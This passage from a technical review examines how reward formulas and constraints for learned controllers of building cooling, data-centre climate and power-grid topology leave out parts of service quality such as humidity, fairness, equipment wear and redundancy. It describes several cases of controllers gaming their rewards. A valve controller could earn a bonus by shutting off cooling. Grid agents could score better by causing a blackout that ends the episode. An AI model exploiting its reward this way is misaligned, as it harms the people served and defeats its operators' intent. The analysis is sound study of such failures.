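They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer conveys, some combination of proxy and limit on the agent's ability does better than the best policy chosen without any information. In the building example, too, the best result comes at an intermediate point. The theorem establishes that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it in practice.

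A last weakness of the 2022 experiments is that they compare smaller networks with larger ones, whereas the operator of a chiller plant wants to know whether people will be worse off than under the old rules. Later papers come closer to answering this. *Correlated Proxies* builds its baseline for the insulin task by imitating a conventional feedback controller tuned by the simulator's original designers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does much the same for the merge task, using a standard model of human driving. Both baselines still run inside simulators, where the experimenters can calculate the true reward for any policy.

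## Cooling and heating in buildings and data centres

Nobody can calculate the true reward in a working building. The people running a trial must use meter readings, a list of limits and any feedback from occupants to judge whether a new controller serves people as well as the old one did. The trials that DeepMind, Google and Trane ran at a campus and a commercial complex are useful for studying that judgement because Luo and colleagues describe in unusual detail what went wrong.

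### How the controller chose its actions

The reward counted only the chiller plant's energy use, so comfort, equipment life and everything else had to be handled through the constraints. The engineers could have penalized the controller for each violation instead, but they found it very hard to get anyone to specify penalty values.

The forecasts came from ten neural networks of the same design, which started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. Given the current readings and a possible action, each network forecast 25 numbers: the plant's average power over the next fifteen minutes and, for each constrained reading, the highest or lowest value it would reach. The controller used the mean of the ten forecasts, $\mu$, as its estimate and their standard deviation, $\sigma$, as a measure of uncertainty. The forecasts tend to differ more for actions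 that are rare in the data.

Every five minutes, the controller went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that respected the limits on actions. Most were close to the current settings, and a few were further away.
2. For each constrained reading with an upper limit $u$, it discarded the candidates for which $\mu_c+\sigma_c>u$.
3. In 95% of steps, it chose the remaining candidate with the lowest $\mu_E+\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy.
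4. In the other 5%, it chose at random, with a strong preference for candidates with a low $\mu_E-\sigma_E$.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). An action with a forecast of 44.6°F passes if $\sigma$ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.6. Suppose two actions pass, one with a forecast of 400 kW and a $\sigma$ of 5, the other with a forecast of 395 kW and a $\sigma$ of 15. The controller normally adds $\sigma$ to the forecast and takes the first action, because 405 is less than 410. In an exploring step it subtracts $\sigma$ and favours the second, because 380 is less than 395, and the result shows whether the lower forecast was right.

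The baseline controller took over if no candidate remained after step 2 or if a reading exceeded its limit by more than a tolerable amount. Staff could also switch the learned controller off by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

Deciding how many chillers to run did not fit this scheme. A chiller could not start or stop more than once every two hours, so switching one off safely required a forecast of cooling demand two hours ahead. The engineers wrote rules for this decision by hand and left the quicker ones to the networks. They did not let the controller choose the order in which the chillers run, because the limits on how running hours are shared among them span several weeks. The limits on starts, stops and running hours, which people had set in advance, gave the equipment some protection from wear.

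### Tests of the forecasts and the sensors

The early version of the controller that ignored its own actions had a low forecasting error. The baseline controller had rarely changed its settings, so a network could forecast energy use well from the other readings alone. To catch this failure, Luo and colleagues wrote unit tests, small checks that each examine one behaviour.

The engineers first worked out, from expert knowledge and past records, how the plant should respond to each setting. For example, at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), two chillers use more power than one, while at 800 tons they use less. To test a model, the engineers took one recorded moment, changed a single setting, held everything else fixed and compared the change in the forecast with the expected change. In one test, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit to either side of 42°F.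 They collected a few dozen such relationships and averaged the errors into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the number of inputs and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the baseline. They accepted some changes that made the ordinary forecasting error worse.

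These unit tests are good at catching a controller that has learned a poor model of its plant. But they can only check quantities that the networks forecast, which here were energy and the 24 constrained readings. If humidity is not among them, the tests cannot check how warmer water affects it.

The engineers tested the sensors differently, by comparing pairs of readings. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the main supply pipe, so plotting one reading against the other should give a straight line. Some of the points lay well off the line, and at one chiller they jumped when someone recalibrated the sensor. This check works because the two sensors sit in nearly the same water, but few aspects of service quality have a second sensor for comparison.

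The engineers also found sensors that were stuck at one value, reported physically implausible values, or used different units from the constraints. Mismatched units are particularly awkward because the log can show perfect compliance with a constraint that restricts nothing. For example, if the limit is a maximum of 45°F but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 15°C (59°F) is recorded as 15 and passes.

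### The savings

Running the two controllers on alternate days gave them broadly similar weather. But cooling takes more energy on hot days and when buildings are full, so a simple comparison could favour whichever controller got the easier days. Luo and colleagues grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by its number of hours. They dropped the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. A later section discusses how small a difference this design can detect.

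The savings of about 9% and 13% probably understate the improvement over ordinary practice, because the engineers had tuned the baseline controller while preparing the sites. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, probably because there are fewer ways to run machines that are close to full capacity.

Part of the saving almost certainly did not make the occupants any worse off. The baseline used one fixed target for the temperature of the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The learned controller often chose a lower target, which increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more.

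However, the percentages do not cover the whole building. The reward counted the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that blow air across the coils. If warmer water made those fans run harder, their extra energy use would have offset some of the saving.

### The claim about comfort

Luo and colleagues base their conclusion about comfort on a chart showing how often each constrained reading stayed within its limit at one of the sites. The learned controller did about as well as the baseline. They report no occupant survey or complaint count.

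The paper describes a system that should keep temperature and humidity in a comfortable range and supply enough fresh air. Its example constraints concern the plant, such as the temperature of the supply water, its flow rate and how often a chiller may start. Meeting these limits indirectly supports the claim about comfort, because if the water is cold enough and enough of it flows, the rest of the building can usually work as before.

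The limit on supply water temperature may have protected humidity as well. At times the learned controller raised the water to that limit of 45°F, much as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, so humidity would have settled at the level that water temperature produces. That level may well have been comfortable. But the chillers accepted setpoints of up to 52°F, and if the managers had chosen a limit of 50°F because the rooms stayed cool enough, the chart could have shown the same compliance while the rooms became noticeably damper.

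### Would a missing constraint have shown itself?

The facility managers could recognise a violation when they saw one but struggled to list their constraints in advance. Before the trials, they worked with the engineers and Trane to make the list as complete as they could. Some of the constraints were complicated. One temperature limit, for example, was a nested formula of minimums and maximums over six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

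The engineers discovered overly strict constraints in two ways. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and ruled out every candidate action, so the controller stopped producing recommendations and the engineers had to find the conflict. In other cases, they compared the two controllers' decisions and saw that the baseline had taken an action the learned controller would also have taken if a constraint had not prevented it. They then worked with Trane to relax that constraint.

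A missing constraint would have caused neither problem. It leaves the controller more actions to choose from, so one is always available, and it tends to increase the savings. The automatic handover to the baseline would not have helped, since it responds only to listed constraints.

Comparison with the baseline is the check most likely to have worked. Luo and colleagues made it regularly, and it does show when the learned controller does something new, but new behaviour can also be an improvement. For example, the 47°F chiller setpoints looked like a breach of the 45°F limit but turned out to be legitimate. If a setting had made the air clammy, the engineers would have seen an unfamiliar setpoint and a lower energy bill. Someone would still have had to think of humidity or walk through the building to find the problem. The managers' ability to recognise a problem on sight is therefore very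 useful, but only if they see the rooms as well as the plant data.

The trial results support only the conclusion that the learned controller kept the plant within the managers' limits about as reliably as the baseline did. Nothing in them suggests that the trials missed a decline in comfort.

### Comfort reduced to temperature

Other designers include comfort in the reward, so readers can see exactly how they define it, usually by air temperature. A later section compares this approach with using constraints.

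Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, simulated eight houses at a research site in Ben Guerir, Morocco. Each house is one zone, and the learned controller chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for every zone. Its reward at each ten-minute step is

$$r_t=-\omega\lambda_E P_t-(1-\omega)\lambda_T\sum_{i=1}^{8}c(T_{i,t}).$$

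$P_t$ is the power used for heating and cooling, $\omega$ sets the balance between energy and comfort, and $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ are scaling constants. The comfort penalty $c$ is zero if a zone's temperature is between 20 and 26°C, and otherwise equals the number of degrees outside that range.

The best-known alternative to such a rule is the predicted mean vote, which estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed it around 1970, and it is now part of an international standard. Its inputs are air temperature, radiant temperature (the warmth coming from walls, windows and other surfaces), air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. A companion formula converts the vote into a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people, which is 5% even at a vote of 0 and about 10% at +0.5 or −0.5.

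Ziadi and colleagues explain that they did not use the predicted mean vote because it needs sensors that their site lacks. This is a fair reason not to use the full index, but the controller already receives one of the index's inputs, the humidity in every zone, so the reward could have included a simple humidity penalty. A deeper limitation is that the simulation does not model the moisture that people and their activities add to the air. Even with a humidity penalty, the simulated controller would have learned from rooms that were drier than real ones.

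A reward based on the predicted mean vote may still leave parts of comfort unmeasured. Ordinary buildings have no sensors for clothing or activity, so engineers have to assume those values, and they often assume air speed too. The reward can therefore appear to cover six aspects of comfort while the controller responds to changes in only two or three. The index also doesn't account for stale air, noise or light.

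Two common learning algorithms produced very different service when trained with the same temperature-only reward formula. One used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based baseline, and at least one zone was outside the comfort range in 15.4% of steps. The other used 27.6% less energy, with such violations in 37.8% of steps. Both controllers beat the baseline on energy and comfort, but it was not a demanding baseline, with violations in 46.6% of steps.

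The controller with the larger saving served one household very badly. Zone 6, which has eight occupants in 16 square metres, accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the range over the simulated year, an average of 1.2°C for every hour. Because the reward adds up the penalties from all the zones, a controller can score higher by saving energy and leaving the room that is hardest to keep in range uncomfortable. Temperature is measured and included in the reward, but the reward omits fairness between households, which is a separate dimension of service quality.

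### Empty rooms and mild weather

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, examine a reward that includes comfort only when someone is present. They used sbsim, a simulator calibrated to a real two-storey office building in Mountain View, California. Its reward is

$$r=0.2\,C_1-0.4\,C_2-0.4\,C_3,$$

where $C_2$ and $C_3$ are the energy cost and carbon emissions on a scale from 0 to 1. The comfort term $C_1$ lies between −1 and 0. It is zero if all the occupied zones are within their temperature band, and also whenever the building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature.

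If the reward counts comfort only when a room is occupied, the service depends on how the system determines occupancy. A cleaner at night or someone working alone at the weekend may not count as an occupant, and then their comfort has no weight. Most people would agree that an empty office doesn't need to be heated to 22°C, but some things in a building still need protection when no one is there, such as pipes in a frost or walls that grow mould if the air stays damp.

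The rule also relies heavily on the controller's ability to look ahead, since a building that has cooled overnight takes time to warm up. Li and Zhang found that the software multiplies two discount factors together, so each five-minute step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.891. They put the effective planning horizon at 46 minutes, too short to prepare for people arriving. With a factor of 0.891, discomfort two hours from now counts for about 6% of its full value. With a factor of 0.99, which seems to be what was intended, it would count for 79%.

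None of this caused any measured discomfort in the experiments. The simulated day was in early July, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20°C, and the building stayed comfortable without active heating. A fixed policy that kept both setpoints at their minimum all day had no comfort violations and cost $35.51, compared with $41.27 for the old schedule and $37.18 for the standard learned controller. Most of the learned controller's extra cost over the fixed policy came from starting its training with records of the old schedule. A controller that started without them got the cost down to $35.57. Changing the weight on comfort from 0.2 to 0.05 hardly affected the cost.

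Weather can make a weak comfort term look sufficient in a trial. If the cheapest policy also keeps the building comfortable, the trial cannot show whether the reward protects comfort or ignores it. Li and Zhang limit their findings to mild conditions and expect colder climates to require active heating. The difference in incentives did appear when they corrected the discount and doubled the comfort weight to 0.4. The controller then heated the building well before people arrived, and the cost rose to $38.49.

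### The closed valve

Designers sometimes find a loophole before the controller reaches a building. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a system for two hotels in which a learned controller sets the valves that let chilled water into each air-conditioning unit. Every five minutes it chooses how far to open each valve, from 0 to 100%. The reward has four terms:

- a comfort penalty, which is zero if the temperature is within 0.5°C of its target and reaches −1 at 2°C
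- an energy term, which depends on whether energy use $E$ is above or below a target $T$
- a small cost for moving the valve
- a small cost for having it open.

When energy use $E$ is above the target $T$, the energy term is a penalty, $-\alpha(E-T)$. When it is below the target, the formula allows a bonus of $\beta(T-E)$. Ali and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because the controller could earn the bonus by closing the valve, even as the guests' comfort fell sharply.

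A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why. The weights in the final design are 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy, and $\alpha$ is usually 1.5. Suppose $\beta$ were also 1.5 and the energy target were 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller would earn $0.6\times1.5\times0.5=0.45$ for closing the valve and using no energy. The worst possible comfort penalty is $0.4\times1=0.4$, so the hot room would score +0.05, more than the 0 for a comfortable room exactly on its energy target. With $\beta=0$, the controller can still avoid energy penalties by closing the valve, but it earns nothing for using less energy than the target.

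The cap on the comfort penalty contributes to the problem and remains in the design. Once a room is more than 2°C off target, the penalty stops increasing. In one simulated training run, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps beyond that point, where the comfort term provided no signal about which direction was better.

Unlike the Moroccan site, the hotels have a working estimate of the predicted mean vote for each unit, and their controller also reads humidity. But the comfort term in the reward uses only temperature. There may be good reasons not to rely on the estimate yet, since it depends partly on a modelled radiant temperature.

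Ali and colleagues retired the first generation of the controller before it operated any valves. It had been trained in a simulator built from hotel records, which predicted what would happen next by finding the seven most similar past moments and copying how the readings had changed. Because the old control system had opened valves when rooms were hot, open valves and hot rooms occurred together in the records, and on some units the simulator behaved as if opening a valve did not cool the room. In the simulator for one hotel, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units, although they rose together in the raw data. Even with a perfect reward, a controller trained on those units could have learned that opening a valve saves energy.

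The engineers corrected the energy forecasts by adding physical rules, but decided to start again because of five problems together. The cause-and-effect relationships in the substitute were fragile and differed from unit to unit. Policies trained from scratch reached situations that the records did not cover, and every remedy that worked kept them close to the recorded data, where a simulator was unnecessary. The substitute could not be used to score the outcome that mattered. It took almost two minutes to start and had to be trained again on powerful hardware for each site. The controller was also fixed after training, so it could not adapt.

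The second generation learns each night from what happened in the hotel, and a penalty keeps it close to the policy already in use. Neither generation has controlled a real room. Since 19 September 2026, the older policy has run on 104 units in shadow mode, in which the system records the controller's advice without carrying it out. These runs have already shown that the fans in some units were off in 23% of cycles, although the historical data showed them always on. Energy results will not be available until a meter is repaired. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy in a real building, and they plan a trial on alternate days to test for these effects.

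### Humidity and hardware life in data centres

A data centre can be cool enough for its servers but humid enough to corrode them slowly. Le, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, studied a test site in the tropics that cools servers with outside air, which saves energy because the chillers hardly have to run. The local air averages 27°C, well below the 40°C that many modern servers tolerate. In controlled tests lasting 1,235 hours, the servers ran as fast at 37°C as at 25°C.

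Moisture is a bigger problem. Outside air contains fine particles and corrosive gases, and many of these contaminants begin to absorb water at a relative humidity of about 65%, forming pastes and acids that attack circuit boards. The local average humidity is about 71%. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which zinc corroded about nine times as fast at 95% humidity as at 75%, with the same level of sulphur dioxide. They also cite a study of Microsoft data centres by Manousakis and colleagues, which found that disk failures were ten times more correlated with humidity than with temperature. That correlation doesn't measure how much damage humidity does, and those centres used outside air for cooling. Other research found that humidity had little effect on reliability in clean, recirculated air, so leaving it out of the reward may be harmful only in buildings with open vents.

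A controller can lower the relative humidity by mixing some of the servers' hot exhaust into the incoming air, because warmer air can hold more moisture. If this makes the air too hot, a cooling coil has to bring the temperature down, which takes energy. A reward that covered only energy and temperature would provide no reason to do any of this on an average day. The reward that Le and colleagues use for their simpler controller has a term for each:

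$$\hat r=-(p_f+p_c)-\zeta_1\max(t-t_{\text{th}},0)-\zeta_2\max(\phi-\phi_{\text{th}},0).$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_c$ are the power used by the fans and the cooling coil, and $t$ and $\phi$ are the temperature and relative humidity of the air supplied to the servers. The penalties begin when either $t$ or $\phi$ exceeds its threshold. Even with humidity included, someone still had to choose the weights $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$. With fixed weights, training sometimes produced a controller that minimised only energy use or only violations. A second version adjusted the weights during training until the limits held, and did better on both energy use and violations when the researchers tested it with data recorded at the site.

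The formula does not include hardware life. It uses the thresholds as a proxy, because failures happen too late and too rarely to serve as a reward. Le and colleagues quote an industry guideline in which the failure rate at 37.5°C is 1.61 times the rate at 20°C. If 1.25% of hard disks fail per year at the lower temperature, about 2% fail at the higher one. In a room with 1,000 disks, that means roughly five failures in a three-month trial instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Alternating the controllers by day would make the difference even harder to detect, because both would be wearing out the same disks.

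### Rewards written by a language model, and split between controllers

The humidity term came from researchers who had studied corrosion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, have a language model write the reward from an operator's instructions. For a task that asks for low power use and a set room temperature, the published example is, in mathematical form,

$$R=1-\frac{|T-T_{\text{target}}|}{5}-0.5\,\frac{P}{100{,}000},$$

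cut off at −1 and +1. $P$ is the total power of the servers and cooling equipment. If it is in watts, being 1°C off target costs as much as using another 40 kW.

The reward omits humidity because the operator sets no humidity target in this task and the controller has no humidity readings, not because the language model overlooked an instruction. In another task, for a room with dehumidifiers, the operator sets a target and the controller has readings, and the trained system kept humidity within its permitted range throughout the simulation. The reward therefore tends to include what the operator thought to ask for and can leave out what the operator did not consider. The facility managers faced the same difficulty in writing their constraints.

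The selection process does not correct for omissions in the operator's request. The system generates five candidate rewards at a time, trains controllers on each, and ranks them by how well they meet the operator's targets and objectives. Two candidates that differ only in how they treat a dimension missing from those targets would get the same rank. This kind of automated search can therefore produce a reward that fits the request very well but still omits whatever the operator left out.

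The rewards also omit temperature swings. A room that alternates between 21 and 23°C around a target of 22°C earns the same temperature score as one that stays at 23°C. Engineers have treated swings as worth limiting in their own right. Le and colleagues describe an earlier system, CoolAir, that controlled both the average supply air temperature and its variation. Swings may matter more now because, as Li and colleagues point out, servers training AI models switch between idle and peak power very quickly. The simulated controllers in Li and colleagues' study make one decision every fifteen minutes, so a swing that begins and ends within that interval may not affect the reward.

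The cut-off at −1 can leave even temperature unprotected. If $P$ is in watts and exceeds 400 kW, the formula gives −1 or less at any temperature, so the controller always receives exactly −1. The training scenes may well be small enough to avoid this. But the same paper mentions a rise in heat load from 700 to 900 kW as an ordinary upgrade, and at that size this version of the reward would be the same whatever the controller did.

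*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that simulates the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and divides the work between controllers with different rewards. One group runs the cooling towers, and its reward is the negative of the towers' power use. Another sets the flow and temperature of the liquid that reaches the servers, and its reward depends only on server temperature, with cooler being better. Together the rewards cover energy and temperature, but no single controller's reward balances the two. The tower controllers are not penalised when the servers run hotter, nor are the server controllers penalised for pumping far more liquid than necessary, although pumps use power and wear out. Naug and colleagues describe the thermal link between the tower and server levels as weak, which should limit the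 conflict in this system.

### Trials at working data centres

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, report case studies on the cooling system of a real data centre, with energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control. Their system has a collection of learned controllers and a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with sensor data. The twin predicts the effects of a controller's proposed action, and an expert reviews the action before it is used. They designed the system partly in response to declining trust among operators. In industry surveys they cite, the share of operators confident in AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

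A preview like this could help with unmeasured aspects of service quality, since an expert may notice a problem that nobody has listed. However, the expert sees only what the twin simulates. If the twin models only temperature and power, the expert could spot an overheated rack but not corrosion.

Zhang and colleagues add that the savings came without any violation of the service-level agreement, the contract in which an operator promises its customers certain conditions. This claim is better supported than the similar one about comfort in the chiller trials, because a data centre's customers can negotiate limits on temperature and humidity and hold the operator to them, whereas office workers have no such contract. Service quality can still decline in ways the contract doesn't cover. If the contract requires an inlet temperature below 27°C and the controller raises the average from 22°C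 to 26°C, the operator still complies, but the disks' owner will have to replace a few more of them each year.

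## Power grids

Unlike a data centre's customers, most electricity customers cannot negotiate their terms of service. Grid operators and regulators decide what counts as good service for them, and when a learned controller operates the grid, its reward determines part of what they would otherwise decide.

### Topology control and how simulators score it

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to substations near the users. Each line has a thermal limit. If a line carries too much current for too long, it heats up and sags, and may damage equipment or touch something below. Operators cannot choose the route power takes, because physics determines how current divides among the available lines. They can pay generators to change their output, which is expensive, or change how the lines are connected.

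Changing the connections is called topology control, and each change costs almost nothing. A substation typically has two or more busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and loads connect. If an operator moves some of these connections to a second bar, the substation becomes two separate electrical nodes, and power takes different routes through the grid. This can relieve an overloaded line, but the number of possible actions is large, about 67,000 for a benchmark grid with 36 substations.

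Most research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE, which has organised competitions for learned controllers since 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the entries. By default, the controller, or agent, can change one substation and one line in each five-minute step of simulated time. If a line stays above its limit for several steps, the simulator disconnects it, which pushes its current onto other lines and can start a cascade of disconnections.

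An episode ends early if any load or generator loses its connection. The competition score is −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that does nothing, and 80 for keeping the grid running to the end. The last 20 points are for reducing energy losses, so the score depends mostly on survival. The simulator handles voltage without the agent.

Real operators also follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid must keep working after any single component fails. Sources disagree about whether Grid2Op enforces it. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) lists an N-1 violation among the events that end an episode, but van der Sar and colleagues describe the standard rules as covering only the intact grid. The second account is probably more accurate, because the competitions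 later tried to make agents act more securely by adding an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

### What the reward formulas leave out

Entrants could write their own rewards for training, and they made very different choices.

| Entry | Reward at an ordinary step | At a blackout | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C-2020 | Spare capacity on all lines, minus a penalty for overloads | −200 | Number of switching operations |
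| Binbinchen-2020 | Loading of the single worst line | −300 | Every other line |
| SMAAC-2021 | Share of generated power that reaches the loads | −1 | How close any line is to its limit |
| AlphaZero-2022 | Falls with overloads and with each line out of service | No separate penalty | Cost and switching |
| D3QN-2020 | Weighted sum of cost, overflow, distance from the reference topology and spare capacity | No separate penalty | Number of switching operations |
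| LJNAgent-2024 | Loading of the worst line, plus 4 for doing nothing | −10 | Distance from the reference topology |

The most common ingredient is the line-loading margin. If $F_e$ is the current on line $e$ and $L_e$ its limit, then

$$R_{\text{margins}}=\sum_e\left(1-(1-M_e)^2\right),\qquad M_e=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{F_e}{L_e}\right).$$

For a line within its limit, each term simplifies to $1-(F_e/L_e)^2$, so an idle line scores 1 and a fully loaded one scores 0. A line at 150% also scores 0. Because the formula adds up all the lines, a grid with one overloaded line can score higher than a grid whose lines are all moderately loaded. In a grid with 20 lines, 19 lines at 50% and one at 110% score 14.25 in total, while 20 lines at 60% score 12.8. The A3C-2020 entry corrects this by subtracting 50 times each overload, so the 10% overload removes 5 points and the first grid's total drops to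 9.25.

The margin formula also barely penalizes lost redundancy. Suppose two parallel lines supply a town, each at 10% of its limit. Together they contribute 1.98 to the reward. If the agent disconnects one, the other rises to 20% and scores 0.96, while the disconnected line scores the full 1 because it carries no current. The total falls by just 0.02, although a single fault would now cut off the town. AlphaZero-2022 handles this better because it multiplies the reward by about 0.61 for each line out of service.

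D3QN-2020 is the only entry in the table that rewards staying close to the reference topology, the layout in which every element of a substation connects to the same busbar. Its weights are 200 for avoiding overflow, 30 for cost, 20 for distance from the reference and 3 for spare capacity. The weights reflect relative priorities only if the four terms have similar ranges. Distance is a poor measure of switching wear, because an agent that splits and restores a substation ten times a day ends at a distance of zero, while one that leaves it split all week switches only once but stays away from the reference.

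LJNAgent-2024, which won the 2023 competition, discourages switching more directly with a bonus for doing nothing. The bonus is large compared with the line-loading term, which cannot exceed 2. But if one action lowers the worst line's loading from 120% to 90% and it stays there, the added reward makes up for the lost bonus by the third step. The bonus is a proxy for both wear and operator effort, but every switch forfeits the same amount, whether the equipment is new or near the end of its life.

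None of the formulas depends on who loses power. Cutting off one village ends the episode with the same penalty as cutting off a city. This rightly gives the agent a strong reason to avoid every disconnection, but operators in a real emergency may have to disconnect some customers to save the rest, and they care whether those customers include a hospital. Because its training episodes always end at the first disconnection, the agent gets no practice in choosing whom to disconnect or in restoring supply afterwards.

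Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same algorithm with six rewards on a grid of 14 substations. Without an opponent, the choice of reward made little difference, and agents survived between 84% and 89% of the time steps. Those given a constant reward of 1 for each step survived, with no information about line loading, reached 88%. Survival varied more among agents that trained against an opponent and then ran without one, from 45% to 74%. The tests therefore do not establish that rewards are interchangeable, and agents with similar survival may still differ in wear or security.

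### When ending the episode pays

If the reward is usually negative, an agent that maximises total reward can do better by causing a blackout, because that ends the episode and stops further deductions. Suppose an agent loses one point per step for energy losses and other costs, and loses 200 points for a blackout. Running the grid successfully for a full week of 2,016 steps scores −2,016, while blacking it out at once scores −200.

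Discounting changes the comparison. If each step costs $c$ and $n$ steps remain, ending the episode pays when the blackout penalty is smaller than

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is at most 100, so a penalty of 200 is enough. If the engineers raise $\gamma$ to 0.999 to make the agent plan further ahead, the value for a full week is about 867. The same penalty is then too small, and the agent's preference can reverse.

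The usual remedy is to pay the agent for each step it survives. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark built on Grid2Op with the help of several grid operators, use

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{survive}}+\beta R_{\text{overload}}+\eta R_{\text{cost}}.$$

The survival term is never negative, the overload term can take either sign, and the cost term is never positive. The remedy works only if the weights keep the total positive in ordinary operation. If the designers later increase $\eta$ to give costs more weight, they could bring the problem back.

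This flaw is easy to notice in a simulator because a blackout is obvious. It could be harder to see in a live plant. The chiller controller described earlier always had a negative reward, but it could not end the day early. If engineers stopped counting energy use whenever an override took control, a similar controller might earn more reward by triggering the override, and its recorded performance would improve.

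### Adding topology deviation and switching to the reward

Some of the missing dimensions are easy to count, so designers can add them to the reward. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent three rewards. The first was a version of the line-loading margin. The second counted how many substations differed from the default layout, as a proxy for robustness, and the third counted switching actions within an hour or a day, as a proxy for equipment wear and operator effort.

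They trained a series of agents with different reward weights instead of fixing one set. Their method starts with agents that each optimize a single reward, then tries the intermediate weights predicted to give the largest improvement. An operator can then choose among the resulting policies.

The policies had to trade the rewards off against one another. Those that stayed closer to the default layout often earned a lower reward for line loading, because relieving a busy line sometimes requires splitting a substation. The grid could be operated securely with very little switching, but improving line loading further required more. The added rewards for staying near the default layout and for switching rarely also conflicted, since an agent that rarely switches leaves a split substation split for longer. An operator who wants less wear from switching may therefore have to accept a less robust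 grid.

Lautenbacher and colleagues also compared how long the agents kept the grid running, as a percentage of a simulated week.

| Random line failures | Three rewards | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

These gains are large, but the evidence for them is thin. The grid had only five substations, and testing used two weekly scenarios. Oddly, agents trained on line loading alone did better with frequent failures than with moderate ones, which looks like noise. For each training run, the researchers picked the longest-surviving of several multi-reward policies, then compared its survival time with that of a single policy trained on line loading. Some of the advantage may come from having several policies to choose from.

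The switching reward also doesn't accurately reflect equipment wear. It depends on the number of switches so far in the current interval, so after the first switch, the reward is lower at every step until the interval ends. With hourly intervals, a switch in the first five minutes lowers the reward for twelve steps, while the same switch in the last five minutes lowers it for one. The wear is the same in both cases, but the agent receives more reward if it waits. Once the count passes a threshold, further switches in that interval add no penalty.

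Nobody yet knows how heavily a reward should penalize switching. Marchesini and colleagues note continuing debate about how often operators can safely switch each component without degrading it. Grid2Op's cooldown periods, which stop an agent from using the same equipment again immediately, limit the harm from a poorly chosen penalty. So does a common rule that activates the agent only when a line is close to its limit.

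### How far the agents are from a control room

Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms on month-long episodes. The survival rate is the average share of the month that the grid stayed in operation. They tested the topology agents alone and with simple rules taken from operators' practice: do nothing when every line is below 95% of its limit, and in one version also restore the original layout. The table gives the best algorithm in each category, with the agents limited to 50 topology actions.

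| Grid | Topology, no rules | Topology, with rules | Changing generator output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 36, with maintenance and line attacks | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118, with maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118, with maintenance, attacks and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A rate of 0.28 means the grid failed after a little over eight days on average. Real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes and must run for years, so the algorithms in the table are far from reliable enough for an operator to leave in charge. They were general-purpose algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, however, and specialised competition entries do better.

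The agents that survived longest also tended to change the layout actively. This agrees with the conflict that Lautenbacher and colleagues found, so a higher survival rate may come with more switching. The RL2Grid reward has no term for the number of switches or the distance from the original layout.

Results from 2026 are considerably better. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action. Their agent considers only the actions with the lowest predicted loads and acts only when the grid is near its limits. On the 14-substation grid, it survived all 2,017 steps of a roughly week-long episode. So did a greedy search that simulated every action, while an ordinary learned agent averaged 1,679 steps. On the 36-substation grid, the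 new agent earned 94.6% of the greedy search's reward and took under a millisecond per decision, while the search took 184 milliseconds.

On the largest grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's new agent survived up to 284% longer than the ordinary agent. If the ordinary agent failed early, the new one could still have fallen short of a full episode, and these episodes are not directly comparable with RL2Grid's month-long ones. The improvement comes from focusing even more on line loading, which the simulators already measure well. Dogoulis and Cordy report reward, steps survived and decision time, so their comparison does not show whether the new agent switches more than the ordinary one.

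Learned controllers still struggle to withstand attacks on power lines. When van der Sar and colleagues tested agents against an opponent that attacks lines, agents with the best combination of design choices survived only 8.65% of the time steps, even on the small grid. An agent that cannot reliably withstand the loss of a line does not meet the N-1 standard, even if its margins are good in normal operation.

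### Voltage where meters are scarce

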